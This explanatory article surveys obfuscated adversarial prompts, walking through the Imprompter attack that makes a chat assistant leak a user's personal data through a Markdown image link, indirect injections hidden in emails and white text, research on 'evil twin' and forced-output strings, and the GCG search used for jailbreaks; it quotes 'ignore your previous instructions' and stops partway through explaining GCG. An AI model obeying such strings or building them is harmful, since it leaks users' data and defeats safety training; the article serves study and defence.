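# Obfuscated adversarial prompts: text that a language model follows and people cannot read, and the Imprompter attack of 2024

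## What is an obfuscated prompt, and whom does it attack?

An obfuscated prompt is text containing an instruction that a language model follows but a person cannot make out. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a job applicant, Alice, who finds such a text on a prompt-sharing website and pastes it into a chat assistant along with her cover letter. The reply is empty, so she tries another prompt. By then, the assistant has already sent her name, phone number, email address and home town to the attacker's server.

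Alice is invented, but researchers in San Diego and Singapore ran the attack on commercial chat assistants in 2024. To understand how apparent nonsense can have such an effect, readers need to know roughly what a model does with text and what the software around the model does with its output.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several, down to single letters if necessary. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* points out that, as a result, no text can contain a token that is new to the model. Even a jumble of Cyrillic, Hindi and stray punctuation that would make a person stop reading reaches the model as a sequence of familiar tokens in an unfamiliar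 order.

From that sequence the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the opening "So long and thanks for" as an example. With the vocabulary cut to four words for illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats to produce a whole answer. Developers also train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that the probable continuation of an instruction is text that carries it out. Any sequence of tokens that makes the right continuation probable can serve as the instruction, even if it isn't good English.

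How probable the model finds a desired output can be written as one number, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the output's probability. If the desired next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Lower is better, and for an output of several tokens the losses add up. In training, developers keep the text fixed and adjust the model's parameters (also called weights, the numbers with which it computes) until the loss falls. An attacker can turn this around by leaving the parameters alone and changing the prompt. Fu and colleagues write c for the conversation so far, x for the prompt and y for the output the attacker wants, and look for the x with the smallest value of

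−log P(y | c; x).

The formula has no term for whether a person can read x, so a search for a low loss can produce unreadable text, though it does not have to.

An attacker can't try every possible prompt. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build such texts, counts about 10²⁵⁰ different strings of fifty tokens for a vocabulary of 100,000. Attackers usually guide the search with the gradient, a calculation of how the loss would respond to small changes in the input. Computing a gradient requires access to the model's parameters, which attackers have when a model has open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. Companies often keep the exact weights behind their chat assistants private, but many products were developed from open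 models, and a prompt made on the related open model may also work on the product, which researchers call transfer.

### How text turns into action

A language model on its own produces only text. To send an email or open a web page, it needs other software to act on that text, and the combination is called an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves the word for fairly independent systems that plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act with little or no human oversight. Fu and colleagues use it more loosely, for any language model that can use tools, so an ordinary chat assistant that can search the web counts as an agent. Their definition is more useful here because the attack on Alice requires no long-range planning.

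The link between model and tool is a matter of format. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Norway. The model, trained to use tools, produces something like `get_weather(city="Oslo")` in place of an answer. The surrounding software scans the model's output all the time for text of this shape. When it finds some, it

1. halts the model,
2. runs the tool with the values given in the brackets,
3. adds the result to the text that the model has before it, and
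4. lets the model continue.

The model triggers this by outputting a tool call. Some vendors have their models write tool calls like a line of Python, while others use JSON or XML-style tags, and the chat window normally hides them from the user. The software recognises a tool call by its format, so a well-formed call caused by a stranger's text looks the same as one caused by the user's question.

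### How a picture carries data out

In Alice's case the tool was a humble one, the display of pictures. Chat assistants format their replies in Markdown, a simple notation in which asterisks make italics and an image is an exclamation mark, a caption in square brackets and an address in round ones. For instance:

`![cat](example.com/cat.png?colour=grey)`

The chat window displays this as a picture. To do so, the browser requests the file from the server at the given address, and the request contains the complete address, including the part after the question mark. Whoever runs the server can therefore read the word "grey" in its records. If "grey" were replaced with something from a private conversation, they could read that too. Security people call this exfiltration, the sending of a user's data out to an attacker.

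The user does not have to click anything. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a security researcher's account from 2023, describes how this works in Microsoft's assistant of that name. Text planted on a web page, perhaps in a comment or an advertisement, leads the model to write an image link. The chat window turns the link into a picture, and the browser automatically contacts the attacker's server to load it. In the *Imprompter* demonstration, the server returned a single transparent pixel, so Alice saw an empty reply. Her browser's request also revealed her IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection.

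The channel was well known by the time *Imprompter* appeared. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about such attacks, considered the obfuscation the novel part of the paper and noted that Mistral, which makes one of the assistants, had since restricted images. A few months earlier, he had written about the same vulnerability in GitHub's Copilot Chat and listed previous cases, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q. Blocking images from unknown servers closes this route, but an attacker might still extract data through any other tool that can contact an outside address. In 2026, Willison reported a vulnerability in the tool Anthropic's Claude uses to fetch web pages, even though its designers had tried to prevent leaks.

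### Victims and attackers

Alice was the victim of a prompt injection, in which a third party's text made the model act against its user. In a jailbreak, a different and widely known kind of attack, the attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes. The user wants the model to break its maker's rules, for example by writing something it was trained to refuse, and gets what they asked for if the jailbreak succeeds.

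In a prompt injection, the user may never see the harmful text. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with access to someone's email. An attacker sends the user an unsolicited message that contains a malicious prompt. When the user asks the agent to summarise the latest email, the agent also sends the user's emails to the attacker. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's message as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to treat retrieved text as information rather than instructions, but models sometimes follow it anyway.

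Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak as an attack on the model's safety training and a prompt injection as any text that overrides instructions from an application or a user, regardless of who is harmed. By that definition, a customer who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out a prompt injection, and the victim is the shop. They call an injection direct if the text is in the user's message and indirect if it comes in through a web page, an email or a document. Alice's case doesn't fit this scheme well, because the text was in her message but she hadn't written it, and she was the victim.

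Vendors want their models to give some weight to what the user types and none to commands that turn up in a web page. Because Alice pasted the unreadable prompt as her own request, the model gave the attacker's commands the weight meant for hers. Fu and colleagues also consider routes that need less help from the victim, such as a web page or an email that the user asks the agent to summarise. The possible damage grows with the agent's tools, because an agent that can book hotels or delete files can do so for an attacker too. For the theft of personal data, at least, it seems more useful to classify attacks by who is harmed, because this separates people who misuse an assistant from people whose assistant is used against them.

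### Three ways to hide an instruction

Many prompt injections are in plain language, such as "ignore your previous instructions", but the attacker then risks a person reading them. Damianakis and Psounis describe obfuscation as "changing the form while keeping the meaning". It works because a model can use text that people cannot read and that many filters do not recognise. Attackers usually combine it with another trick. Of 252 obfuscated attack texts that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, only four relied on obfuscation alone, and most of the others combined it with a direct command.

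A program had optimised the prompt that Alice pasted by swapping tokens one at a time and keeping the swaps that lowered the loss. The result is a jumble of word fragments, foreign scripts and punctuation. It can't be decoded into a sentence, because nobody encoded one. Fu and colleagues write that the only way to find out what such a string does is to try it. They concede that a reader who already knows the purpose of their example can spot a few telling words in it, which suggests that legibility comes in degrees.

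Encoded or encrypted text differs because it starts as an ordinary sentence that a rule transforms. The simple cipher ROT13 moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "What is the capital of France?" becomes "Jung vf gur pncvgny bs Senapr?". Most people cannot read that at sight, but anyone who recognises the cipher can undo it in a minute, and a model that has learned it can answer the question. Stronger encryption needs a key, which the model must obtain.

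Attackers can also leave the wording alone and hide the text itself. Some characters are invisible but still reach the model as tokens, and a document can contain writing that no one will notice. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, describes how a researcher named Bargury put a 300-word prompt for ChatGPT into what looked like a company's meeting policy, in white letters of size one. Willison describes a similar trick from 2025, in which a web page posing as a technical guide contained an instruction in one-pixel type aimed at Google's programming tool Antigravity. Damianakis and Psounis count invisible characters as obfuscation but classify hidden page text under delivery, because the model receives normal sentences. The distinction makes no difference to the person at the screen, but it matters for a filter, which receives the same normal sentences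 as the model.

### Perplexity, or how surprising a text is

An optimised string looks wrong to a person, and a language model can put a number on how wrong. The number is perplexity. One takes the text, asks the model how probable each token was given the tokens before it, multiplies these probabilities to get P, the probability of the whole text, and computes for a text of n tokens

perplexity = (1/P)^(1/n).

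The root is needed because every extra token makes P smaller, so any long text would look improbable without it. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a product of 1/64. The inverse is 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. Three tokens with a probability of 1/1000 each have a product of one in a billion, and the cube root of a billion is 1,000. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines the measure as e raised to the average loss of the tokens, which gives the same figures.

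A perplexity of 4 means, loosely, that the model's prediction at each step was as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. *N-gram Language Models* shows this with a toy language of three colour words. Any text has a perplexity of 3 if all three words are equally probable, but if the model gives "red" a probability of 80 per cent, a text of four reds and a blue has a perplexity of only 1.89.

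Perplexity and the attacker's loss both come from the model's probabilities, but the loss measures how unlikely the attacker's desired output is given the prompt, while perplexity, in this context, measures how unlikely the prompt itself is. The attacker wants a low loss, and an optimised string tends to have high perplexity. The model therefore assigns a high probability to the attacker's tool call after the string, even though it assigns a very low probability to the string as a piece of writing.

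Fu and colleagues measured obfuscation by perplexity, using Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They report that ordinary text scores below 10 on this model, and they called a prompt obfuscated if it scored far above its plain-language counterpart. Scores from different models are not comparable, because they depend on the model and on how it splits text into tokens. A larger limitation is that perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, which is only a proxy for how hard the text is for a person to understand. A column of random serial numbers would score high but conceal nothing, while ordinary English in white letters on a white page could score low even though readers would not see it.

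## Can a model follow text that people cannot read, and why?

Experiments support the claim that an unreadable string can preserve an instruction's meaning, so that the model responds much as it would to the plain-language prompt. They also support a different claim, that a string can force one fixed output, such as a particular sentence about a footballer. A string of this second kind may have no other use.

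A string that forces one fixed sentence could not have produced the web address that Alice's assistant wrote, because the address contained her name and phone number, which the attacker did not know when making the string. The model had to find those details in the conversation and put them in the right place, which is much closer to following an instruction. Forced outputs show how tightly a jumble of tokens can control a model, but an attack like this one depends on the string preserving the meaning of an instruction.

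### Measuring whether two prompts have the same effect

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable prompts that would make a model behave in the same way as ordinary ones. They called these prompts evil twins and judged how closely each matched its original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

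A prompt gives every possible answer some probability. If p* is the original prompt, p the candidate and d an answer, then

KL(p* ‖ p) = the average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)],

where the average runs over answers that the model writes in response to p*. The result is zero only if both prompts give every answer the same probability. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no". The original prompt makes each equally likely, and the candidate gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. For "yes" the difference of the logarithms is ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, and for "no" it is ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. The average is 0.51. Most of that comes from the candidate making "no" so unlikely.

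A real model has too many possible answers to list, so Melamed and colleagues estimated the divergence by averaging over 100 answers that the model wrote to the original prompt. They also used these answers to guide the search. Since log P(d | p*) does not depend on the candidate, the string with the lowest estimated divergence is the one that makes the 100 answers most probable. This is the attacker's loss summed over many outputs.

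In the main experiment, they did this for 100 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, on the open-weight chat model Vicuna 7B. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same answers and asked it to guess each prompt. For the original prompt "Describe the star formation process.", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a divergence of 16.3. The search produced a string with a divergence of 4.4, which begins "Produ bundcules", continues with three Cyrillic letters and ends "cation of stars efect".

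With natural logarithms, a divergence of 16.3 means that a typical answer is about 12 million times less probable after the paraphrase than after the original. For the garbled string, the factor is about 80. Both factors cover a whole answer, so the effect on each token is much smaller. If the answer were 100 tokens long, the paraphrase would lower the probability of each token by about 15 per cent on average, and the garbled string by about 4 per cent.

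The comparison is a little unfair to the paraphrase, because the search optimized for this score and GPT-4 made a single guess. GPT-4's guesses also sometimes changed the task. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", it suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which adds a garden, drops the number and scored 19.4. The garbled twin scored 3.7. It contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", Hungarian for "two", so a person who tried could work out some of its meaning.

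When the search began from GPT-4's guess, the garbled result had a lower divergence than the guess in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent when it began from arbitrary tokens. Many of the best twins are therefore readable sentences that the search has garbled, so it isn't surprising that some of the original words remain.

### Evil twins on other models

Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 twins made on Vicuna to 14 models, including commercial ones whose parameters they could not see. GPT-4 compared each response with the original prompt and rated it 3 if it answered faithfully, 2 if it got the general idea and 1 if it was completely wrong. The results for some of the models were:

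| Model | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| Vicuna 7B | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Mistral Small | 67 | 12 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Only Claude 3 Haiku gave faithful answers to fewer than half of the twins. The companies behind the commercial models use different vocabularies and training data, so a quirk in Vicuna's parameters can't alone explain why the strings work. The commercial models also failed outright more often than Vicuna did. Without ratings for the readable originals, it is unclear how much of a model's normal performance a score of 75 represents.

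In Pythia, a family of open models that differ only in their number of parameters, twins made on a large model worked very well on smaller ones, but twins made on a small model did worse on larger ones.

Researchers ran two further tests to find out which features of a twin affect the model. In one, Melamed and colleagues randomly shuffled the tokens of each prompt and of its twin, then compared how much each shuffle changed the model's behaviour. On the Pythia models, shuffling the plain prompt nearly always had the larger effect. On Mistral 7B, shuffling the twin had the larger effect in about three-quarters of the pairs, and on Vicuna there was no clear difference. Token order evidently matters more in some models than in others.

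The other test replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text. A replacement generally disturbed a twin more than a plain prompt, and very few tokens in the Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 twins were harmless to replace. This counts against what Melamed and colleagues had suspected from looking at their twins, that a few telling words drove the output and the rest was padding. If that were so, most replacements should have had no effect.

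### Forcing one exact sentence

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) studied how to force a model to write a chosen text. They collected 800 target texts, 200 each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, company emails and AdvBench, a set of toxic sentences that safety researchers use. For each one, they searched for a 20-token string that would make the model write it. They tested the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2. A string counted as successful if the reply contained the target word for word.

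| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The toxic sentences were the easiest to elicit from every model, although developers had trained the models to avoid such text. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that safety training may not carry over to inputs so unlike ordinary language. They also found that the toxic and Wikipedia sentences had the lowest perplexity of the four groups, meaning that these sentences were already the most predictable to the models. This may explain part of the effect.

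The search's success depended heavily on how predictable the target text was. When the target was a random series of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. The string seems to make the model produce a sentence that was already fairly likely, rather than spelling out the output. Cherepanova and Zou also tried a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They could make it produce 36 per cent of 60 sentences about the books, compared with 66 per cent for the original model.

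The success rate fell sharply as targets got longer. It was 91 per cent on Vicuna 7B and 71 per cent on Llama 2 7B for targets of up to ten tokens, but below 20 and 10 per cent respectively for targets of more than 22 tokens. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the string most influences the first few words, after which the model is increasingly continuing its own text. Lengthening the string from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate for Wikipedia sentences on Llama 2 7B from 40 to 67 per cent.

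A simpler alternative is to write "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. On Vicuna 7B this plain request worked better than the successful strings, with an average loss of 0.09 per token on the Wikipedia sentences against 0.26. On Llama 2 7B the strings worked better, with a loss of 0.60 against 1.9, so a jumble of tokens made the target more probable than a request that contained it in full.

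Small edits usually stop these strings from working. Cherepanova and Zou report in their introduction that fewer than 20 per cent still work after losing one token, but their robustness section reports only that over 70 per cent fail, so nearly 30 per cent could still work. Changing two or more tokens stopped over 90 per cent, and moving at least four stopped over 95 per cent. Removing the punctuation left fewer than 3 per cent working. An attacker therefore needs the string to arrive intact, and some defences exploit this by rewriting the input.

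Under the word-for-word test, one wrong word in the output counts as a failure, so the strings look more brittle than they would by a looser standard. In one case, the target sentence described *Moskva*, an album by the Russian pop group Glukoza, and the model produced a sentence about an album called *Moskva* by a different Russian band. The string failed to produce the exact sentence but conveyed most of its subject.

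### Asking questions about garbled passages

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of whether garbled text keeps its meaning. They garbled a passage using a search that started from the passage's own words, shuffled and with exclamation marks scattered among them. The search then swapped tokens to find the string that two open models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, were most likely to translate back into the original. The researchers then asked plain English questions about the garbled passage, none of which had been used in the search.

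One set of passages stated invented facts about things that don't exist, so that no model could answer from memory. For example, "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" became a jumble of code fragments, German words and brackets that still contained "stock", "20%" and the company's name. The other set was 100 easy word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The table gives the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

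| Version of the passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Garbled by the search | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The bottom row helps put the other results in proportion, because shuffled words were enough to answer more than half of the factual questions, which Duan and colleagues marked by looking for the right keyword. Someone who sees "GoldMine", "stock" and "20%" can guess what the 20 per cent refers to. Arithmetic is a better test of understanding, because the solver has to know which number belongs to what. On arithmetic, the text found by the search gave twice the accuracy of shuffled text, so the search must have added some information about how the words relate. The models still did far worse than on the original problems.

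Larger models generally did better. Llama 3 70B correctly answered 93 per cent of the garbled fact questions and 75 per cent of the arithmetic, compared with 63 and 50 per cent for the 8B version. GPT-4o scored 88 and 53 per cent. The ability doesn't seem to come from chat training, since models without such training solved around 40 per cent of the garbled problems after seeing eight readable examples. The same models solved 71 and 87 per cent of the original problems.

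Duan and colleagues also trained models on about 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with the instructions garbled. About half the time, a judge preferred these models' answers to those of models trained on readable instructions. A control experiment weakens this as evidence that garbled text carries meaning. On a broad set of test questions, Llama 3 8B scored 0.557 after training on readable instructions, 0.547 after training on garbled ones and 0.516 after training with none, so much of the benefit must have come from the answers. The garbled instructions made a clearer difference for Llama 3 70B, which scored 0.748 with them and 0.631 without any.

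### Do the surviving words explain it?

Duan and colleagues think that a model identifies the words that survive from the original, ignores the rest and infers how the surviving words fit together. They tested this by examining the model's internal computation. A model works in stages called layers. Each layer has a list of numbers for every token and revises it based on the tokens before it. The software then turns the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token.

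Duan and colleagues deleted the tokens of the garbled arithmetic problems one at a time and measured how much each deletion changed the last layer's numbers at the end of the text. In Llama 3 8B, deleting a word from the original problem tended to change those numbers more than deleting a piece of noise, so the model gives the surviving words more weight than the noise.

The evidence that the model also puts the words in order is weaker. Duan and colleagues turned the numbers in the inner layers into words, using the step that normally follows the last layer. One original sentence was "Ruiz receives a monthly salary of $500." Its surviving words appeared in the order "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", and the inner layers yielded "a monthly $500 a salary a Ruiz a receives a receives a salary". The natural phrase "receives a salary" appears at the end, but most of the rest follows the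 scrambled order.

The question after the passage seems to help. As the model read the question, the internal numbers for the garbled version moved closer to those for the original, especially at the words that told the model what to look for. Duan and colleagues accept that a garbled passage may therefore work in some contexts and not in others. When they ran the search without any of the original words, the results were clearly worse.

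Models may not need to restore the order of scrambled characters to understand the text. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (January 2026) reports that models given set expressions with scrambled characters often explained the meaning correctly but failed to reproduce the expression. Misspellings such as "efect" don't hinder models much either. According to *Word Form Matters* (2025), models recover the meaning of words with jumbled letters mainly from the form of the word, whereas people shift between form and context depending on how badly the letters are jumbled.

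Word order does matter, though. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared different models' internal representations of the same sentences. The similarity score was 0.47 when both models read the intact sentence, 0.44 when one read a paraphrase, and 0.22 when one read the words in scrambled order. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched almost as well as intact ones, and the difference appeared in later layers. Early layers apparently register which words are present, while later ones use the sentence's structure. This fits the results of Duan and colleagues, in which shuffled words often sufficed for a simple fact but seldom for a sum.

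Surviving words can account for the garbled passages and for twins like the one about soil. They also help to explain transfer, since "aerate soil" has the same meaning for any model that has learned English. They explain forced outputs less well. Cherepanova and Zou found that a string of 20 tokens shared only about two with its target, and strings that shared more did not succeed significantly more often. Some strings did contain words loosely related to their targets. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki", though the sentences themselves never contained such words, and strings for headlines sometimes included "title". Replacing almost any token in an evil twin also disturbs the output, which is odd if only a few keywords produce the effect.

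### Keywords, fillers and the last token

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) resolve much of this in *Evil twins are not that evil*. They had a model continue passages from Wikipedia, then searched for ten-token strings that would produce exactly the same continuations. Their main results come from 208 strings for Pythia 6.9B, and results for five other models were similar.

The researchers first deleted tokens from each string for as long as the model's output stayed the same. They could remove at least one token from 73 per cent of the strings, and those strings lost 2.6 tokens on average. Digits, punctuation and bits of code were over-represented among the deleted tokens. The strings probably contain unnecessary tokens because the search has to fill a fixed number of positions, even when fewer would be enough.

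Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens in turn. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Half the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes, which tended to be related in meaning, as when "Iran" could replace "Tehran". The researchers call these tokens keywords. Other tokens, which they call fillers, had hundreds of unrelated substitutes. A filler can't be deleted, because some token has to occupy its position, but which token hardly matters.

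This may explain the result of the placeholder test on evil twins. The test tried only one replacement, a placeholder, which is itself an unusual token. Hundreds of ordinary tokens might be able to replace a filler even if the placeholder cannot, so the test could easily have made fillers look indispensable.

The last token was a special case, since almost any change to it ruined the output. It often led naturally into the first word of the output. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occurred in the model's training data, but the pair formed by the last token and the first word of the output was about as common as pairs in normal text. This may be because the model predicts what comes next, and the last token is the closest text to that prediction.

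Editing some strings even changed the output as editing an ordinary sentence would. One string led the model to write about the largest city in Arizona, and replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in the string changed "Arizona" to "Canada" in the output. But only about 3 per cent of the replacements changed exactly one word of the output, and among those the new word tended only modestly to match the new token.

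Token order also mattered, which Rakotonirina and colleagues had not expected. When they shuffled all the tokens except the last, the overlap between the old and new outputs averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be because shuffling breaks up pieces of words that belong together. The strings' effect therefore depends on more than which keywords they contain, even though they have almost no grammar.

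Rakotonirina and colleagues also ran the same tests on ordinary text. On average, they could delete 61 per cent of the tokens in a Wikipedia passage without changing the model's continuation, often leaving something like a telegram. Ordinary passages also had keywords, fillers and a crucial last token, and shuffling disrupted them just as much. Models apparently need only a fraction of the text they are given, so a search can supply that fraction and fill the remaining places with junk.

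### A separate path through the network?

Three of the four researchers behind that study had earlier favoured a different explanation. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) proposed that a model processes machine-made prompts through a separate internal pathway from prompts written by people. They gave two small open models from Meta's OPT family factual tasks, such as naming the continent a place is in. The larger model answered correctly 29 per cent of the time with prompts written by people and 46 per cent with optimised strings of five tokens. One of the optimised prompts was the place name followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough".

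The researchers compared which units in the network different prompts activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was between 33 and 66 for two prompts of the same type and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types. Human-written prompts that activated similar units also tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60 on the larger model. When a human-written prompt was paired with an optimised string, the correlation was only 0.13. In the smaller model, the units most typical of optimised strings responded largely to code and punctuation. In the larger one, they also responded to many ordinary words, so the difference may shrink as models grow.

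Kervadec and colleagues concluded that the models had "fortuitously developed a distinct pathway" for unnatural language. This ability must arise in training, because strings optimised on untrained copies of the larger model scored zero in nearly all cases. The idea of a distinct pathway fits Cherepanova and Zou's observation that successful strings form their own cluster in the last layer of Llama 2 7B, away from both plain prompts and random tokens.

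But it describes the difference more than it explains it. Strange input will naturally cause unusual activity, and that activity need not be what produces the right answer. It is hard to see, for instance, how units that respond to fragments of code would help a model name a continent. Kervadec and colleagues say that they found how the processing differs, but not why.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) tested whether evil twins depend on a path of their own inside the model. They made twins for 17 newer open models with up to 3 billion parameters. Like Kervadec and colleagues, they found that a simple classifier could tell twins from plain prompts by the model's internal numbers. They then set the most distinctive of these numbers to zero, which should have harmed the twins more than the plain prompts if the twins depended on their own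 path. In most layers, the harm was about the same.

They also computed the KL divergence between each pair of prompts after every layer. In models with chat training, a prompt and its twin started out alike, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. The models therefore process the two kinds of text somewhat differently, but there is little sign that a twin works because of the numbers that distinguish it from the original prompt, except in the first and last layers of some models.

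The same study helps explain why punctuation matters so much. Melamed, McCabe and Huang removed tokens one by one and found that a single token usually had far more influence than any other. In models without chat training, it was most often a punctuation mark, typically at the end of the prompt. In chat-trained models, it was most often a noun. Plain prompts depended on punctuation and nouns in a similar way. In one twin made for a small model trained on children's stories, removing the final full stop had about six times the effect of removing the next most influential token. A filter that strips punctuation may therefore remove the token that leads into the output.

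Keywords, fillers and a well-placed last token seem the better explanation for strings that preserve meaning, and the separate path looks more like a by-product of odd tokens. It is less clear what explains forced outputs. The last token can explain how the output begins, but hardly how 20 tokens that barely mention a footballer can determine a whole sentence about him.

### Why the search ends in gibberish

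A prompt does not have to be unreadable to work. Melamed and colleagues restricted their search to tokens found in English text, which removed nearly half of the vocabulary. The resulting twins contained fewer strange characters and matched the originals about as well as before. When they penalised unnatural text directly, the twins became more fluent but matched the originals less closely, though they still beat GPT-4's guesses in 81 per cent of cases.

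Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace the gibberish to the fact that the loss, here −log P(a | q) for a prompt q and a desired answer a, takes no account of readability. They add a term for how probable the prompt itself is as a piece of text and minimise

−log P(a | q) − log P(q).

By Bayes' rule, this amounts to looking for the prompt that most probably produced the answer. Suppose a readable question scores 2 on the first term and 30 on the second, a garbled string scores 1 and 90, and lower is better. The usual search uses only the first term, so it picks the string. With both terms, the question has the lower total, 32 against 91. Because there are vastly more garbled strings than readable ones, a search that ignores the second term nearly always ends up with a garbled string.

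The gibberish comes partly from the search method, not only from the goal of the search. Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested several methods on 371 pairs of trivia questions and answers, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The standard token-swapping search found prompts that made the answers more probable than the real questions did, but the prompts were less fluent. Adding the second term to the same search still left them noticeably less fluent than real questions. A different method, which proposes new tokens that fit the tokens around them, produced prompts much closer to natural questions and made the answers only slightly less probable.

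### Results on newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now several years old. The newest commercial model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. One reason is that the search needs a lot of computing power and memory. Melamed, McCabe and Huang gave this as their reason for stopping at 3 billion parameters.

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, avoided the problem with a method that requires only a model's outputs. They used one language model to write prompts that were readable but unrelated to the task. They then tested these prompts and had the same model write variations of the best ones. The four target models ranged from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3.5 27B, the irrelevant prompts gave an average accuracy of 73 per cent over seven sets of questions, compared with 60 per cent for the standard request to think step by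 step.

Such prompts could also make the model misbehave. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, one kind of prompt led Qwen3.5 27B to choose option A in 99.7 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for a direct order to pick the first answer. Calling this kind of prompt "irrelevant" is a slight exaggeration, because Batorski and colleagues had asked for prompts about coming first.

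They also repeated the experiment on GPQA with gibberish, keeping only enough English to specify the answer format. Qwen3.5 27B reached 55 per cent accuracy, as good as with readable irrelevant prompts and well above the 41 per cent it reached with the best standard prompt. But the gibberish made the model choose option A only 57 per cent of the time. Batorski and colleagues infer that a prompt can shift a model's general behaviour without being meaningful, but must be meaningful to force a specific output.

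Neither part of that claim is well established. A prompt with no relevant content may raise accuracy by changing the length or layout of the answers, which would be weak evidence that the model understood it. Cherepanova and Zou had already made older models produce whole sentences using equally meaningless strings. They used gradients to adjust each token, whereas Batorski and colleagues had a language model invent gibberish and kept what worked. The poor result for option A may only show that having a language model invent such strings is a weak way to find them.

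The irrelevant prompts also transferred badly. A prompt found for medical questions on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 gave that model 14 per cent accuracy on school arithmetic, compared with 90 per cent for a prompt found for arithmetic. Evil twins, which keep some of the original prompt's words, worked on most of the models that Melamed and colleagues tried.

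## How are unreadable prompts found?

A program finds an optimised string by swapping tokens in a starting text until the model's loss on the desired output is low. The best-known procedure is greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to jailbreak chat models, but it works the same way for any output. Cherepanova and Zou (a different Zou) used it to make models output the Wikipedia sentences and headlines in their study.

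The searcher first chooses a length, say 20 tokens, and a desired output, such as a tool call, then looks for the sequence of that length with the lowest loss. For their jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues used only the opening of a compliant answer as the desired output, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They did this because a full answer could take many forms, and a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

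With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token strings, far too many to test. A program could instead start with one string, test every string that differs from it in a single token, move to the best one and repeat. Each round would require 20 × 31,999 tests, or about 640,000. Every test means running the model, and a search can take hundreds of rounds. GCG uses the gradient to skip nearly all of these tests.

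### One round of GCG

Gradients describe small, smooth changes, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens. An attacker can still use gradients by treating each position in the string as a row of 32,000 switches, one per token in the vocabulary, with the current token's switch set to 1 and all the others to 0. The gradient gives a slope for each switch, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that switch were turned up a little. Replacing the current token, with slope g₁, with another token, with slope g₂, should change the loss by roughly g₂ − g₁.

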